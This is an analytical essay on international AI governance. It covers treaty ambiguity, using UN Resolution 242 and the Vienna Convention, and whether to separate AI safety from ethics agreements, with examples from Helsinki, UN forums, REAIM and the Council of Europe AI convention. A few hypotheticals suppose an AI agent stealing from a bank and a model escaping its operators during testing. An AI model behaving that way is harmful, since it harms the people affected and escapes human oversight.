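A word in one official language version of a treaty may be broader than its counterpart in another, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. *Article 33. Interpretation of treaties authenticated in two or more languages*, a legal commentary, warns that such differences may come to light only some time after states have concluded the treaty.

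In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed" the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The verb has no settled legal force, because to affirm something can mean to promise it or only to state a belief one already held. The Security Council used the same verb in a 1967 resolution that also contains most of the other techniques.

### "Territories" or "the territories"

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for a British draft that became Resolution 242. In it the Council affirmed that a just and lasting peace should include an Israeli withdrawal, an end to the state of war, and the right of every state in the region to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". It also asked for a special representative to promote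 a settlement. The English text of the first of these principles reads:

> Withdrawal of Israeli armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict

English speakers can take "territories" to mean all of the territories or only some of them. The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most naturally means "from the occupied territories" and so implies all of them.

At least one government wanted the vagueness. Dean Rusk, then the American secretary of state, recalled "much bickering" over whether to write "the" or "all". He said the Americans wanted the clause "left a little vague" so that negotiators could later tidy up the border along the West Bank, and that they had never contemplated any significant grant of territory to Israel.

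Delegates could see the gap before they voted. Tomeh told the Council that the lack of a time limit or procedure almost nullified the mention of withdrawal. He read out a news agency's report that Israelis "could live" with the British formula, which set no timetable and did not mention the prewar lines. The next speaker, Ethiopia's Makonnen, wanted guidelines that would leave the representative "reasonable room and discretion", but he also considered it imperative that Israeli forces leave "the territories occupied as a result of military conflict". The English draft had no "the" before "territories". Ethiopia then voted for the resolution, apparently on its own reading.

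Scholars have argued about the clause ever since. In *Conceived in Law*, Lynk describes a debate over whether it requires a complete withdrawal, permits minor changes to the border, or lets Israel keep some of the land.

### How lawyers read an unclear treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the usual rules for interpreting disputed wording. States adopted the convention in 1969, and it governs treaties, so it does not strictly apply to Security Council Resolution 242, which dates from 1967. Lawyers still use its rules as a guide to interpreting resolutions, and Resolution 242 shows how much these rules can help.

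Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty's words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in their context, which includes the preamble, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. In the preamble to Resolution 242, the Council emphasised the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", which favours complete withdrawal. The phrase "secure and recognized boundaries" favours the opposing reading. The Israeli jurist Ruth Lapidoth, in an analysis for JCPA (2011), a Jerusalem think tank, takes "recognized" to mean "agreed" and concludes that the parties must negotiate the boundaries in good faith. An analysis from JCFA, also in Jerusalem, argues that the resolution does not call for Israel to leave all the territories.

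Under the same article, interpreters must take into account any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, any later practice that shows they agree, and other relevant rules of international law. McHugo (2000), in *Resolution 242*, relies on the law about title to territory and considers any reading that lets Israel acquire land it occupied in 1967 "untenable in international law". Lynk also thinks international law resolves the ambiguity about withdrawal.

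Under Article 32, interpreters may look at the drafting history to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves it obscure or leads to an absurd result. Both sides can draw on that history here. In 1968 the American official Eugene Rostow reminded the Soviet ambassador that India and others had pressed the Council to name the pre-war lines, and that the Council had not accepted that wording. Israel's supporters can treat this as a deliberate refusal to require full withdrawal. But Rusk's recollection suggests that the Americans, at least, had only small adjustments in mind.

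Under Article 33, each authentic language version of a treaty has equal authority unless the parties provide otherwise, and interpreters presume that all the versions mean the same thing. If a difference remains after they apply Articles 31 and 32, they choose the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's purpose. This seems to favour complete withdrawal, because the English text allows that reading and the French text hardly allows any other. An opponent could answer that the Council was working from a British draft, and that French often needs an article where English does not.

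However, Article 33 gives no automatic priority to the language of the negotiations. A commentary in CILJ, a Cambridge law journal, defends this using the example of a treaty between Slovakia and Mexico. Even if officials negotiated the treaty in English, each country's legislators approved the version in their own language, so that version is the best guide to what the country thought it was accepting.

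Commentators even disagree about whether the resolution is a recommendation or a binding obligation. The JCFA analysis treats it as a recommendation to negotiate, while McHugo, in another article, *Resolution 242* (2008), thinks it clear that the resolution "now has binding force".

Lawyers can narrow a dispute with these rules, but someone still needs the authority to decide it. Investment treaties usually provide for arbitrators. Many other treaties do not, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2024 the court advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, but advisory opinions do not bind states, and Israel rejected this one.

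Political declarations are in a worse position than treaties because the Vienna Convention covers only agreements that international law governs. If one signatory of the Paris AI statement thinks another has misread "inclusive", it can complain, but it usually has no court and no agreed method of interpretation to rely on. In practice, each government interprets the text for itself. Drafters could reduce the problem by having the signatories meet regularly to agree on what the words cover. In a treaty, such a decision could count as a later agreement under Article 31.

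### Is a postponed quarrel worth having?

Critics of ambiguity say it only postpones the dispute. Nabil Shaath, a former Palestinian Authority foreign minister, complained that Israel had come to use Resolution 242 "as a way to procrastinate". Tomeh had feared something similar in 1967, and before the vote he read out press reports of new Israeli settlements on the Golan Heights and in the Sinai. A side that already holds what is in dispute can use the delay to strengthen its position.

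Postponing a dispute over words can have value, and part of the record supports this. No Arab state had a peace treaty with Israel in 1967. Egypt signed one in 1979, on the basis of Resolution 242, and Israel withdrew from the Sinai. The two governments could agree on the Sinai without settling what "territories" meant elsewhere. The resolution also provided a basis for Israel's 1994 treaty with Jordan and for the Oslo agreements with the Palestinians. A more precise text would quite possibly not have been adopted in 1967. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the resolution, said later that trying to settle the status of Jerusalem in the same text would have made unanimity much harder, "if not impossible".

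By the survival tests, the resolution did well on adoption and has outlasted many changes of government, but it has failed on common application wherever the land is still in dispute, as in the West Bank. Showing how vague wording usually fares would take comparisons across many agreements. This one case does suggest that delay is useful when states use it to negotiate over something that can still change hands, as Egypt and Israel did in the twelve years they had.

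Negotiators working on AI sometimes have a similar reason to wait. A definition of "advanced AI" written this year may be out of date by next year, and engineers may soon know more about which tests reveal dangerous behaviour. But companies keep building while governments wait. If "appropriate measures" has no agreed meaning, each new model released under a company's own interpretation makes a stricter interpretation harder to introduce. Stix and Maas see a related danger, that a premature agreement will end a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy.

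Whether a word's meaning can be left unsettled also depends on how soon someone will have to apply it. If "trustworthy" appears only among a treaty's aims, governments can spend years working out what it requires, but a clause that requires them to report an "incident" within 24 hours doesn't give them that time.

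## The case for putting safety and ethics in separate agreements

Negotiators can separate the words they must settle now from those that can wait by writing one agreement on safety and another on ethics. Governments could then join either or both. Supporters expect each agreement to attract its own group of willing states, and they expect that governments quarrelling in one forum can still make progress in another.

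The Paris summit of February 2025 offers some support for the first expectation. Britain declined the main statement, but it signed a statement on AI and cybersecurity and joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a group of governments, companies and international organisations concerned with the technology's environmental impact. If France had offered a single text covering everything, Britain would probably have signed nothing. "Sustainable" is one of the words that reportedly put off the Americans, yet Britain accepted it in a separate text.

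In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on two resolutions about military uses of AI. One demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it. The other concerned military AI in general and passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Britain and France did not vote against that one. If the sponsors had included the nuclear demand in the general resolution, they would presumably have lost many of the 49 extra votes it received.

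### Linked tracks, unlinked tracks and protocols

Linked tracks are separate texts that governments negotiate as a package. Different officials may work on each text, but a government accepts all of them or none. A government can therefore concede on one subject in return for a gain on another, but a deadlock over one text can hold up the rest.

If the safety and ethics agreements are not linked, each has its own forum, membership and timetable, so neither negotiation has to wait for the other. A government can't easily trade a concession in one for a concession in the other, because the officials in one forum have no power over the other's text.

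A framework treaty with protocols is a compromise between a single agreement and separate ones. States first join a general treaty that sets out aims, regular meetings and a procedure for adding to it. The more demanding duties go into separate protocols. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, governments promised research and "appropriate measures" but did not limit any chemicals. Two years later they agreed to numerical cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which was open only to states that also joined the convention. Every UN member has since joined both.

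The same design, a framework convention with a separate protocol, did less for the climate. The United States joined the 1992 framework convention but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding targets. It was then the largest emitter, so the protocol failed the first survival test, adoption by the states it needed. Drafters can also let a state join a protocol without joining the parent treaty. The United States has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but in 2002 it ratified two of its optional protocols, on children in armed conflict and on the sale of children.

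An AI framework might require each party to name a contact point and attend a yearly meeting. Separate protocols could cover incident reports and human rights. Choosing what to put in the framework is the hard part, since it is the only text every member has to accept.

### The Helsinki baskets

Diplomats who favour dividing a subject often cite the Helsinki Final Act. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European state, 35 in all, signed it on 1 August 1975. It was a political commitment and not a treaty. During the preparatory talks, officials had sorted the proposals into groups that they called baskets:

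- security: ten principles for relations between states, including respect for existing frontiers, non-intervention and human rights, along with advance notice of large military exercises
- cooperation in trade, science, technology and the environment
- humanitarian matters: family reunification, marriage across borders, travel, working conditions for journalists, culture and education
- follow-up meetings

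The Soviet Union mainly wanted the West to accept the borders left by the Second World War, including the division of Germany. It also hoped for trade and Western technology. Western European governments wanted people and information to move more freely between the blocs, and West Germany insisted on a sentence allowing frontiers to change peacefully and by agreement. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had a low opinion of the humanitarian basket.

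Committees in Geneva worked on the baskets separately for nearly two years, but the consensus rule applied to the whole package, and Western delegations held back on the security basket until Moscow made concessions on the humanitarian one. Moscow would hardly have come to a conference about family reunification alone.

Soviet leaders thought they had conceded little in the Helsinki Final Act in return for acceptance of their borders. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, reportedly assured colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house. Many Americans agreed and accused President Gerald Ford of abandoning Eastern Europe. But Soviet newspapers printed the full text, so citizens could read what their government had signed. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report on whether the state was keeping its promises. In January 1977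 Charter 77 cited the Final Act against the Czechoslovak government. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that the document became a manifesto for dissidents, which the leadership had never imagined.

The Final Act did not protect these people. Soviet courts sent Orlov to a labour camp, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982 under police pressure. The least noticed basket, on follow-up, kept the subject under discussion. At meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, Western delegates raised the cases of individual prisoners, and Soviet delegates could not attend only the security discussion. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the collapse of communist rule in 1989.

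The Helsinki principle that dissidents quoted most, on human rights and freedom of conscience, was in the security basket, a few paragraphs after the one on frontiers, so the usual story about a "human rights basket" is also slightly wrong. The signatories had declared that all ten principles applied equally. Helsinki is therefore good evidence for sorting subjects into compartments and requiring governments to accept them all, but much weaker evidence for moving ethics to a separate agreement.

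A Cold War example supports separate agreements. In 1973, NATO and Warsaw Pact governments opened talks in Vienna on reducing troops in central Europe, separate from the negotiations that led to the Helsinki Final Act. The Vienna talks ended in 1989 without an agreement, but because they had their own forum, their failure did not hold up the Final Act.

### When a split destroys the deal

Parties to a negotiation can also bargain over how many issues it covers. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined what happens when they add or remove issues. Either change can create or enlarge a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let one side gain at the other's expense.

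Suppose State A wants limits on dangerous AI models, and State B wants inclusion, in the form of computing power and training. Either can block a text by staying out. The numbers in this example are invented and stand for what each government expects to gain or lose compared with having no agreement.

| | Safety text | Inclusion text | Both as a package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion costs A a lot | A +3, B +3 | A −6, B +2 | A −3, B +5 |
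| Each text has a loser | A +5, B −2 | A −2, B +5 | A +3, B +3 |
| Inclusion costs A a little | A +3, B +3 | A −2, B +5 | A +1, B +8 |

If the inclusion text would greatly disadvantage A, A refuses the package, and splitting it allows the safety text to be agreed. Advocates of separate tracks usually have this case in mind. If each text disadvantages one of the two states, splitting the package produces no agreement, because B refuses the safety text and A refuses the inclusion text, although both would have accepted the two together. Helsinki roughly fits this second case.

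If including ethics commitments makes state A only slightly worse off, the states can reach agreement with either design. But A gains more from separate agreements and state B gains more from a combined one, so their dispute over the number of documents is about how to divide the gains. B may then threaten not to sign the safety text unless A also accepts the ethics text.

Sebenius warned that complexity, the burden of bargaining and missing information can upset such calculations. The Soviet leaders made this kind of mistake when they judged the human rights language to be a small loss. The calculations also assume that each state can block a text, which is true in a consensus forum but not in a coalition that any willing government can join.

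### The civilian track at the United Nations

Governments have mostly dealt with AI issues in separate, unlinked processes. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI.

Delegations made the non-military limit stricter as they drafted. An early version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing an earlier agreement. Under the next draft, the resolution itself "does not touch" military development or use. By 17 July the limit also covered everything the two bodies might do, in wording the Assembly later adopted. Some governments evidently wanted to be sure that the scientific panel would stay out of their military affairs.

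The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue lasts up to two days, and its topics include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source software and help for developing countries. The UN thus separated civilian from military AI but kept safety and ethics together on the civilian side.

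The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. The United States, which had called both bodies an overreach, sent working-level officials.

The meeting produced no negotiated text. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, and UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI has promise for development if governments weigh the opportunities against the risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit; human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

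The item on human rights looks optimistic compared with the delegations' statements. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Japan and Türkiye also left them out, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments are divided on human rights, and that access to technology is the theme most likely to lead to commitments. Since the Assembly had left the summary to the co-chairs, no delegation had to agree with it.

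The panel's first report put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report these findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and describe a consultation before the Dialogue in which governments ranked help with capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

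That ranking is a reason to hesitate before giving safety its own forum. If developing countries care most about getting computing power and skills, they might accept safety duties in return, and separate agreements would remove that chance. This exchange will matter more if many states can run dangerous systems, because a safety agreement would then need their signatures as well as those of the two countries that now produce nearly all the most capable models.

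States also disagreed on the civilian track. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft about the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate review of UN digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The Assembly had set up the same two bodies without a vote fifteen months earlier.

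### Military AI in two forums

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, is responsible for military AI. Its 2024 resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes AI "in the civilian domain", just as the civilian resolution excludes military AI. A general-purpose model fits this division badly. If it has a dangerous flaw, the UN panel can study the flaw's effects in a hospital but not in a targeting system.

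The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against its 2025 successor. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American concern that the 2025 resolution could begin an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance. That resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting on the subject. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States stayed away and Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants considered options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, and agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

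Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. As in Paris, each government chooses whether to endorse the outcome document. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. According to Just Security, the main reason was the document's wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China accepted the same idea two months later in its Lima statement with the United States, perhaps because it was easier to accept from one rival than from a conference.

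The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 states present, 35 had endorsed the document when the summit closed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The number had risen to 40 by late February, and a later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 states. Three of these, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

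RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the document with the advice of an expert commission that the summits set up. States accepted two of the commission's five main recommendations, on ethical and legal principles and on human responsibility. They left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

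A separate forum can keep out a dispute over the word "inclusive", but it does little about a wider dispute between governments. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that several delegates at the Spanish summit said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. RSIS mentions fears that Washington would annex Greenland.

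### Can the weaker track survive?

Opponents of separate agreements also fear that governments will give money and attention to the one they prefer and neglect the other. There is some evidence for this in the resolution on the UN panel and Dialogue, in which the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invited donors to pay for travel from poorer countries. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured funding for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue has no mandate beyond that session. REAIM's third summit ended without a host for a fourth.

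Extra forums also take up diplomats' time. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, write that AI was on agendas across the UN and beyond in 2025. A large foreign ministry can send a specialist to each meeting, but a small one may have a single official for all of them, who will probably miss the meetings that seem least urgent.

If safety and ethics had separate agreements, ethics would not necessarily be the one neglected. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, is about human rights, and governments have made no comparable treaty on the safety of the most capable models. A single agreement would not guarantee funding for ethics either, since governments could just as easily neglect its ethics provisions.

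Drafters can protect the weaker agreement by giving both agreements one secretariat and one budget, or by reviewing them at the same conference, as the Helsinki states did with their baskets. They can also set a minimum, as the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons does by requiring each state that joins to accept at least two of its protocols. But all these measures link the two agreements again. A government that stayed out of the ethics agreement would help pay for it or face questions about it at the review conference, and might decide to stay out of the safety agreement as well.

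## The case for keeping safety and ethics in one agreement

Supporters of a single agreement doubt that negotiators can separate safety from ethics, or think that doing so would lose more signatures than it gained. They include philosophers, human rights lawyers and the Chinese government, and they don't all want the same agreement.

### Deciding which harms count

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published an editorial in the journal Science called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". They objected to a narrow technical approach that looks for dangers mainly in the AI system itself. The harm a system does also depends on who uses it and who can stop them, so they wanted "sociotechnical" safety work that studies the system in its social setting, as Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra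 Nelson in Science*. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, they thought the technical agenda could not settle how companies should be held accountable for what they build.

Suppose a treaty obliges states to report "serious" AI incidents. An AI agent steals $50 million from a bank, and another system wrongly stops disability payments to 50,000 people. States will have to report the theft if the treaty measures seriousness by the money lost in a single event, and the stopped payments if it counts the people harmed. Engineers can supply both figures, but they can't say which should matter. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that mathematics alone cannot resolve vagueness about safety, and that people also have to deliberate about the politics of developing a system and about where it will be used.

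*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies this to race. Researchers and officials now treat catastrophic misuse as a safety risk but leave racism to "ethics and fairness", where it gets less attention. The paper says the scope of AI safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". It also makes the testable prediction that researchers will describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure causes it.

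A treaty that mentioned only safety would leave out questions of power and legitimacy, even if it defined safety broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a definition that covers both social and catastrophic harms, so much of the work on fairness would count as safety work. But questions of power and legitimacy fall outside it because they are not naturally questions about harm. If a ministry replaced its benefits officers with a system that made fewer mistakes, citizens could still object that nobody had consulted them.

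The argument shows that drafters make an ethical choice when they list dangers, but not that they have to write the ethics into the text. Governments can agree on the list and leave out their reasons, as Sunstein's theory allows. Lazar and Nelson's point is harder to answer when the list omits dangers to people who had no part in drafting it.

### What a state without a laboratory gets

A government with no advanced AI companies has little AI development of its own to limit. If a treaty only restricts the most capable models, such a government benefits whether it signs or not, and signing could bring reporting duties and costs. Rights for its citizens, or access to computing power and training, would give it a reason to join. In the consultation before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments ranked help with building capacity first.

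The Council of Europe's AI convention offers some evidence. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention to countries outside Europe. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the treaty may suit countries with no experience of regulating AI, because it gives them guidance without heavy administrative costs. The Council also developed a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on rights, and in June 2025 it ran a training session on it for participants from 30 countries. Uruguay signed the convention that September, and Brazil, Ghana and Cameroon were among the states that expressed interest in becoming observers. However, no African state has signed, and the convention offers rights and some training but no computing power.

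China puts access to AI first. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan's principles include development, fairness, inclusiveness and respect for national sovereignty, as well as safety and controllability. It calls for helping developing countries with digital infrastructure and skills, and for testing for risks and sharing information about threats. "Fairness" in the plan mostly means fairness between countries, whereas a European lawyer would think first of fairness between people.

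Many developing countries find this persuasive, and they have a safety argument of their own. A hospital that rents its AI from a foreign company can lose it when the company raises its prices or a foreign government imposes sanctions, so for that hospital access and safety are hard to separate. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity that the United States co-sponsored.

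China and the Europeans therefore both want values in the text, but they want different ones. A government can cite sovereignty to refuse the outside scrutiny that human rights language invites, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in its statement in Geneva. An agreement that satisfied both camps would need to contain both principles, probably without resolving the conflict between them. China also doesn't insist on development in every AI arrangement. In September 2026 it agreed with Washington on an incident channel that doesn't include poorer countries.

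### Duties and courts that already exist

Human rights have an advantage over newer terms such as "human-centric" because states already have legal duties to respect them. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) lists 25 human rights instruments that the negotiating states may already have joined, on subjects from torture to disability rights. It adds that the convention creates no new human rights. Governments have to apply their existing duties when they or others use AI.

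Judges have begun to apply human rights law to AI without an AI treaty. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and arrested him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. By contrast, no international court has a settled body of law on "loss of control" to apply if an AI system escaped its operators and harmed someone.

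In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) expects judges and the new treaty to influence each other. The European Court often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own, and it could use the AI convention's principles to work out what privacy requires of an automated system. Hoxtell thinks a national judge could also cite the convention to stop AI from overriding human decisions in ways that undermine fundamental rights.

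The Glukhin case also shows the limits of this argument. By the time of the ruling, Russia had left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out such judgments. Neither the United States nor China has accepted the authority of an international human rights court. Rights language therefore helps people most where courts already protect them.

### A treaty built on rights

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius that September is the best test of whether governments can put shared values into binding AI law. Under Article 1, its purpose is to make activities involving AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". It covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement.

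States that join must adopt or keep measures on human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality (including gender equality), privacy and reliability. They must ensure that people whose rights are significantly affected by a system can get enough information to contest its decisions, and can complain to an authority. States must also assess and reduce risks, including by testing systems before their first use "where appropriate", and set up independent oversight. Each state reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so no court automatically has the authority to decide them.

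The treaty has much less on the safety of AI systems. In Article 12, states promise to promote reliability "as appropriate". Article 13, on "safe innovation", calls on governments to allow supervised environments for testing AI. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a model escaped during a company's internal tests, lawyers could argue over whether the treaty applied. The treaty is closer to an ethics agreement with some safety provisions than to an equal combination of the two.

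### The two exemptions

The convention has broad exemptions for national security and defence. A state need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities will respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary policing, as well as the non-security uses of a system that also has a security use.

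In Hoxtell's account of this clause, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting duties in that field. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate from its member states to agree. Those states are the governments most associated with rights language in AI, but they kept it from applying to their intelligence services, and had just insisted on a similar exemption in their own AI Act.

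The positions were reversed on private companies. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. The Biden administration had little legal authority over other private uses of AI, and Congress was still debating what to do. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, and the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* also names Israel as a supporter. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out.

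Under the compromise, every state must address the risks from private companies, but it can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and duties to those companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the explanatory report. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows three such declarations. Norway chose to apply the principles to companies, the EU chose to do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

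PACE, the Council's own parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Before the final round of talks, ECNL had urged governments not to exempt companies or national security, in its *Open letter CoE AI Convention negotiators do not water down our rights*.

### What the drafters gave up

The drafts show how the duties changed. Stoyanova compares the final text with the first drafts, which did cover companies directly. The Council of Europe (2023) published a later draft that December, with many passages still in square brackets.

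| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same rules for "public or private actors" (2022) | Each state chooses its own measures |
| Individual rights | Rights to see records, to human review and to know that one is dealing with AI (2022) | Duties on states to provide safeguards, and to "seek to ensure" that people know |
| National security | Exemption for "essential" interests in three of four options (2023) | Exemption without the word "essential" |
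| Bans | Duty to create ways to ban some uses, in brackets (2023) | Duty to "assess the need" for a ban |
| Health and environment | Duty to preserve health, with the environment in brackets (2023) | A mention in the preamble |
| Whistleblowers | Duty to protect them, in brackets (2023) | No provision |
| System safety | Requirements for safety, accuracy and robustness, in brackets (2023) | Possible requirements for "quality and security" |

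Governments had not agreed to the bracketed passages, so removing them did not always mean abandoning a settled position. Stoyanova still concludes that the drafters lowered the concrete level of protection, though she doesn't think more abstract duties are necessarily weaker. A court could, for example, interpret "human dignity" broadly.

Negotiators mostly kept the value words and reduced what governments had to do about them. The final text has gender equality in a binding article and uses "democracy" throughout. Negotiators dropped "ethical", which had appeared in two of the three options for the preamble's closing paragraph. The final version of that paragraph refers to "trustworthiness" instead.

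The value words do not fully explain these concessions. The Biden administration wanted a treaty based on rights and objected mainly to binding rules for companies. Many EU governments cared more about attracting a wide range of states than about strict duties, since their own AI Act already bound them. The concessions seem to have widened participation in a binding treaty, and the drafters might have needed them even for a treaty on safety alone. The evidence about motives is limited because the Council keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential and Hoxtell relies largely on interviews.

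### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories: fifteen members of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The treaty was not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. It takes effect about three to four months after the fifth. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

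The concessions on companies secured an American signature in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. The other parties have accepted a weaker text for the sake of a country that may never join. They could strengthen it later by amendment, but every party must accept each amendment.

China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. The Council had invited non-European states that shared its values and aims. China could join later only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it. For the most capable AI models, the convention has so far failed the first survival test. It may do better as a standard for how member governments use AI on their own citizens.

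### Two texts that nearly everyone accepted

Many more governments have agreed to combine safety and ethics when the text was not binding. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its principles include safety and security alongside fairness, privacy, sustainability and human oversight, and it has separate chapters on gender and the environment. It also advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China and Russia accepted the text, which is a reason to doubt that acceptance was a good guide to a government's plans.

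The UN General Assembly went further in resolution 78/265, which it adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI outside the military. It describes such AI as human-centric, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and oriented towards sustainable development. The contested words are therefore part of its description of safe AI, which supports Lazar and Nelson's argument that safety involves values. The resolution also calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and to help developing countries gain access to the technology.

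The United States did not support this agreement for long. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the General Assembly that the United States rejected the Sustainable Development Goals and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. The title of resolution 78/265 includes the phrase "sustainable development". In July 2025 the administration announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, citing the agency's attention to those goals among its reasons. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and it rejoined only in 2023.

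Both texts still stand, and drafters elsewhere can reuse their language. UNESCO has helped dozens of countries assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. But the 2024 consensus has weakened at the UN too, as the divided vote on its AI panel and dialogue showed in November 2026.

The two texts show that states could agree on combined language, at least while Washington supported it. They are weaker evidence of whether states would accept that language along with demanding duties. The resolution was not binding, and because there was no vote, a government with doubts about the word "inclusive" did not have to record them.

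### Does each value word add a veto?

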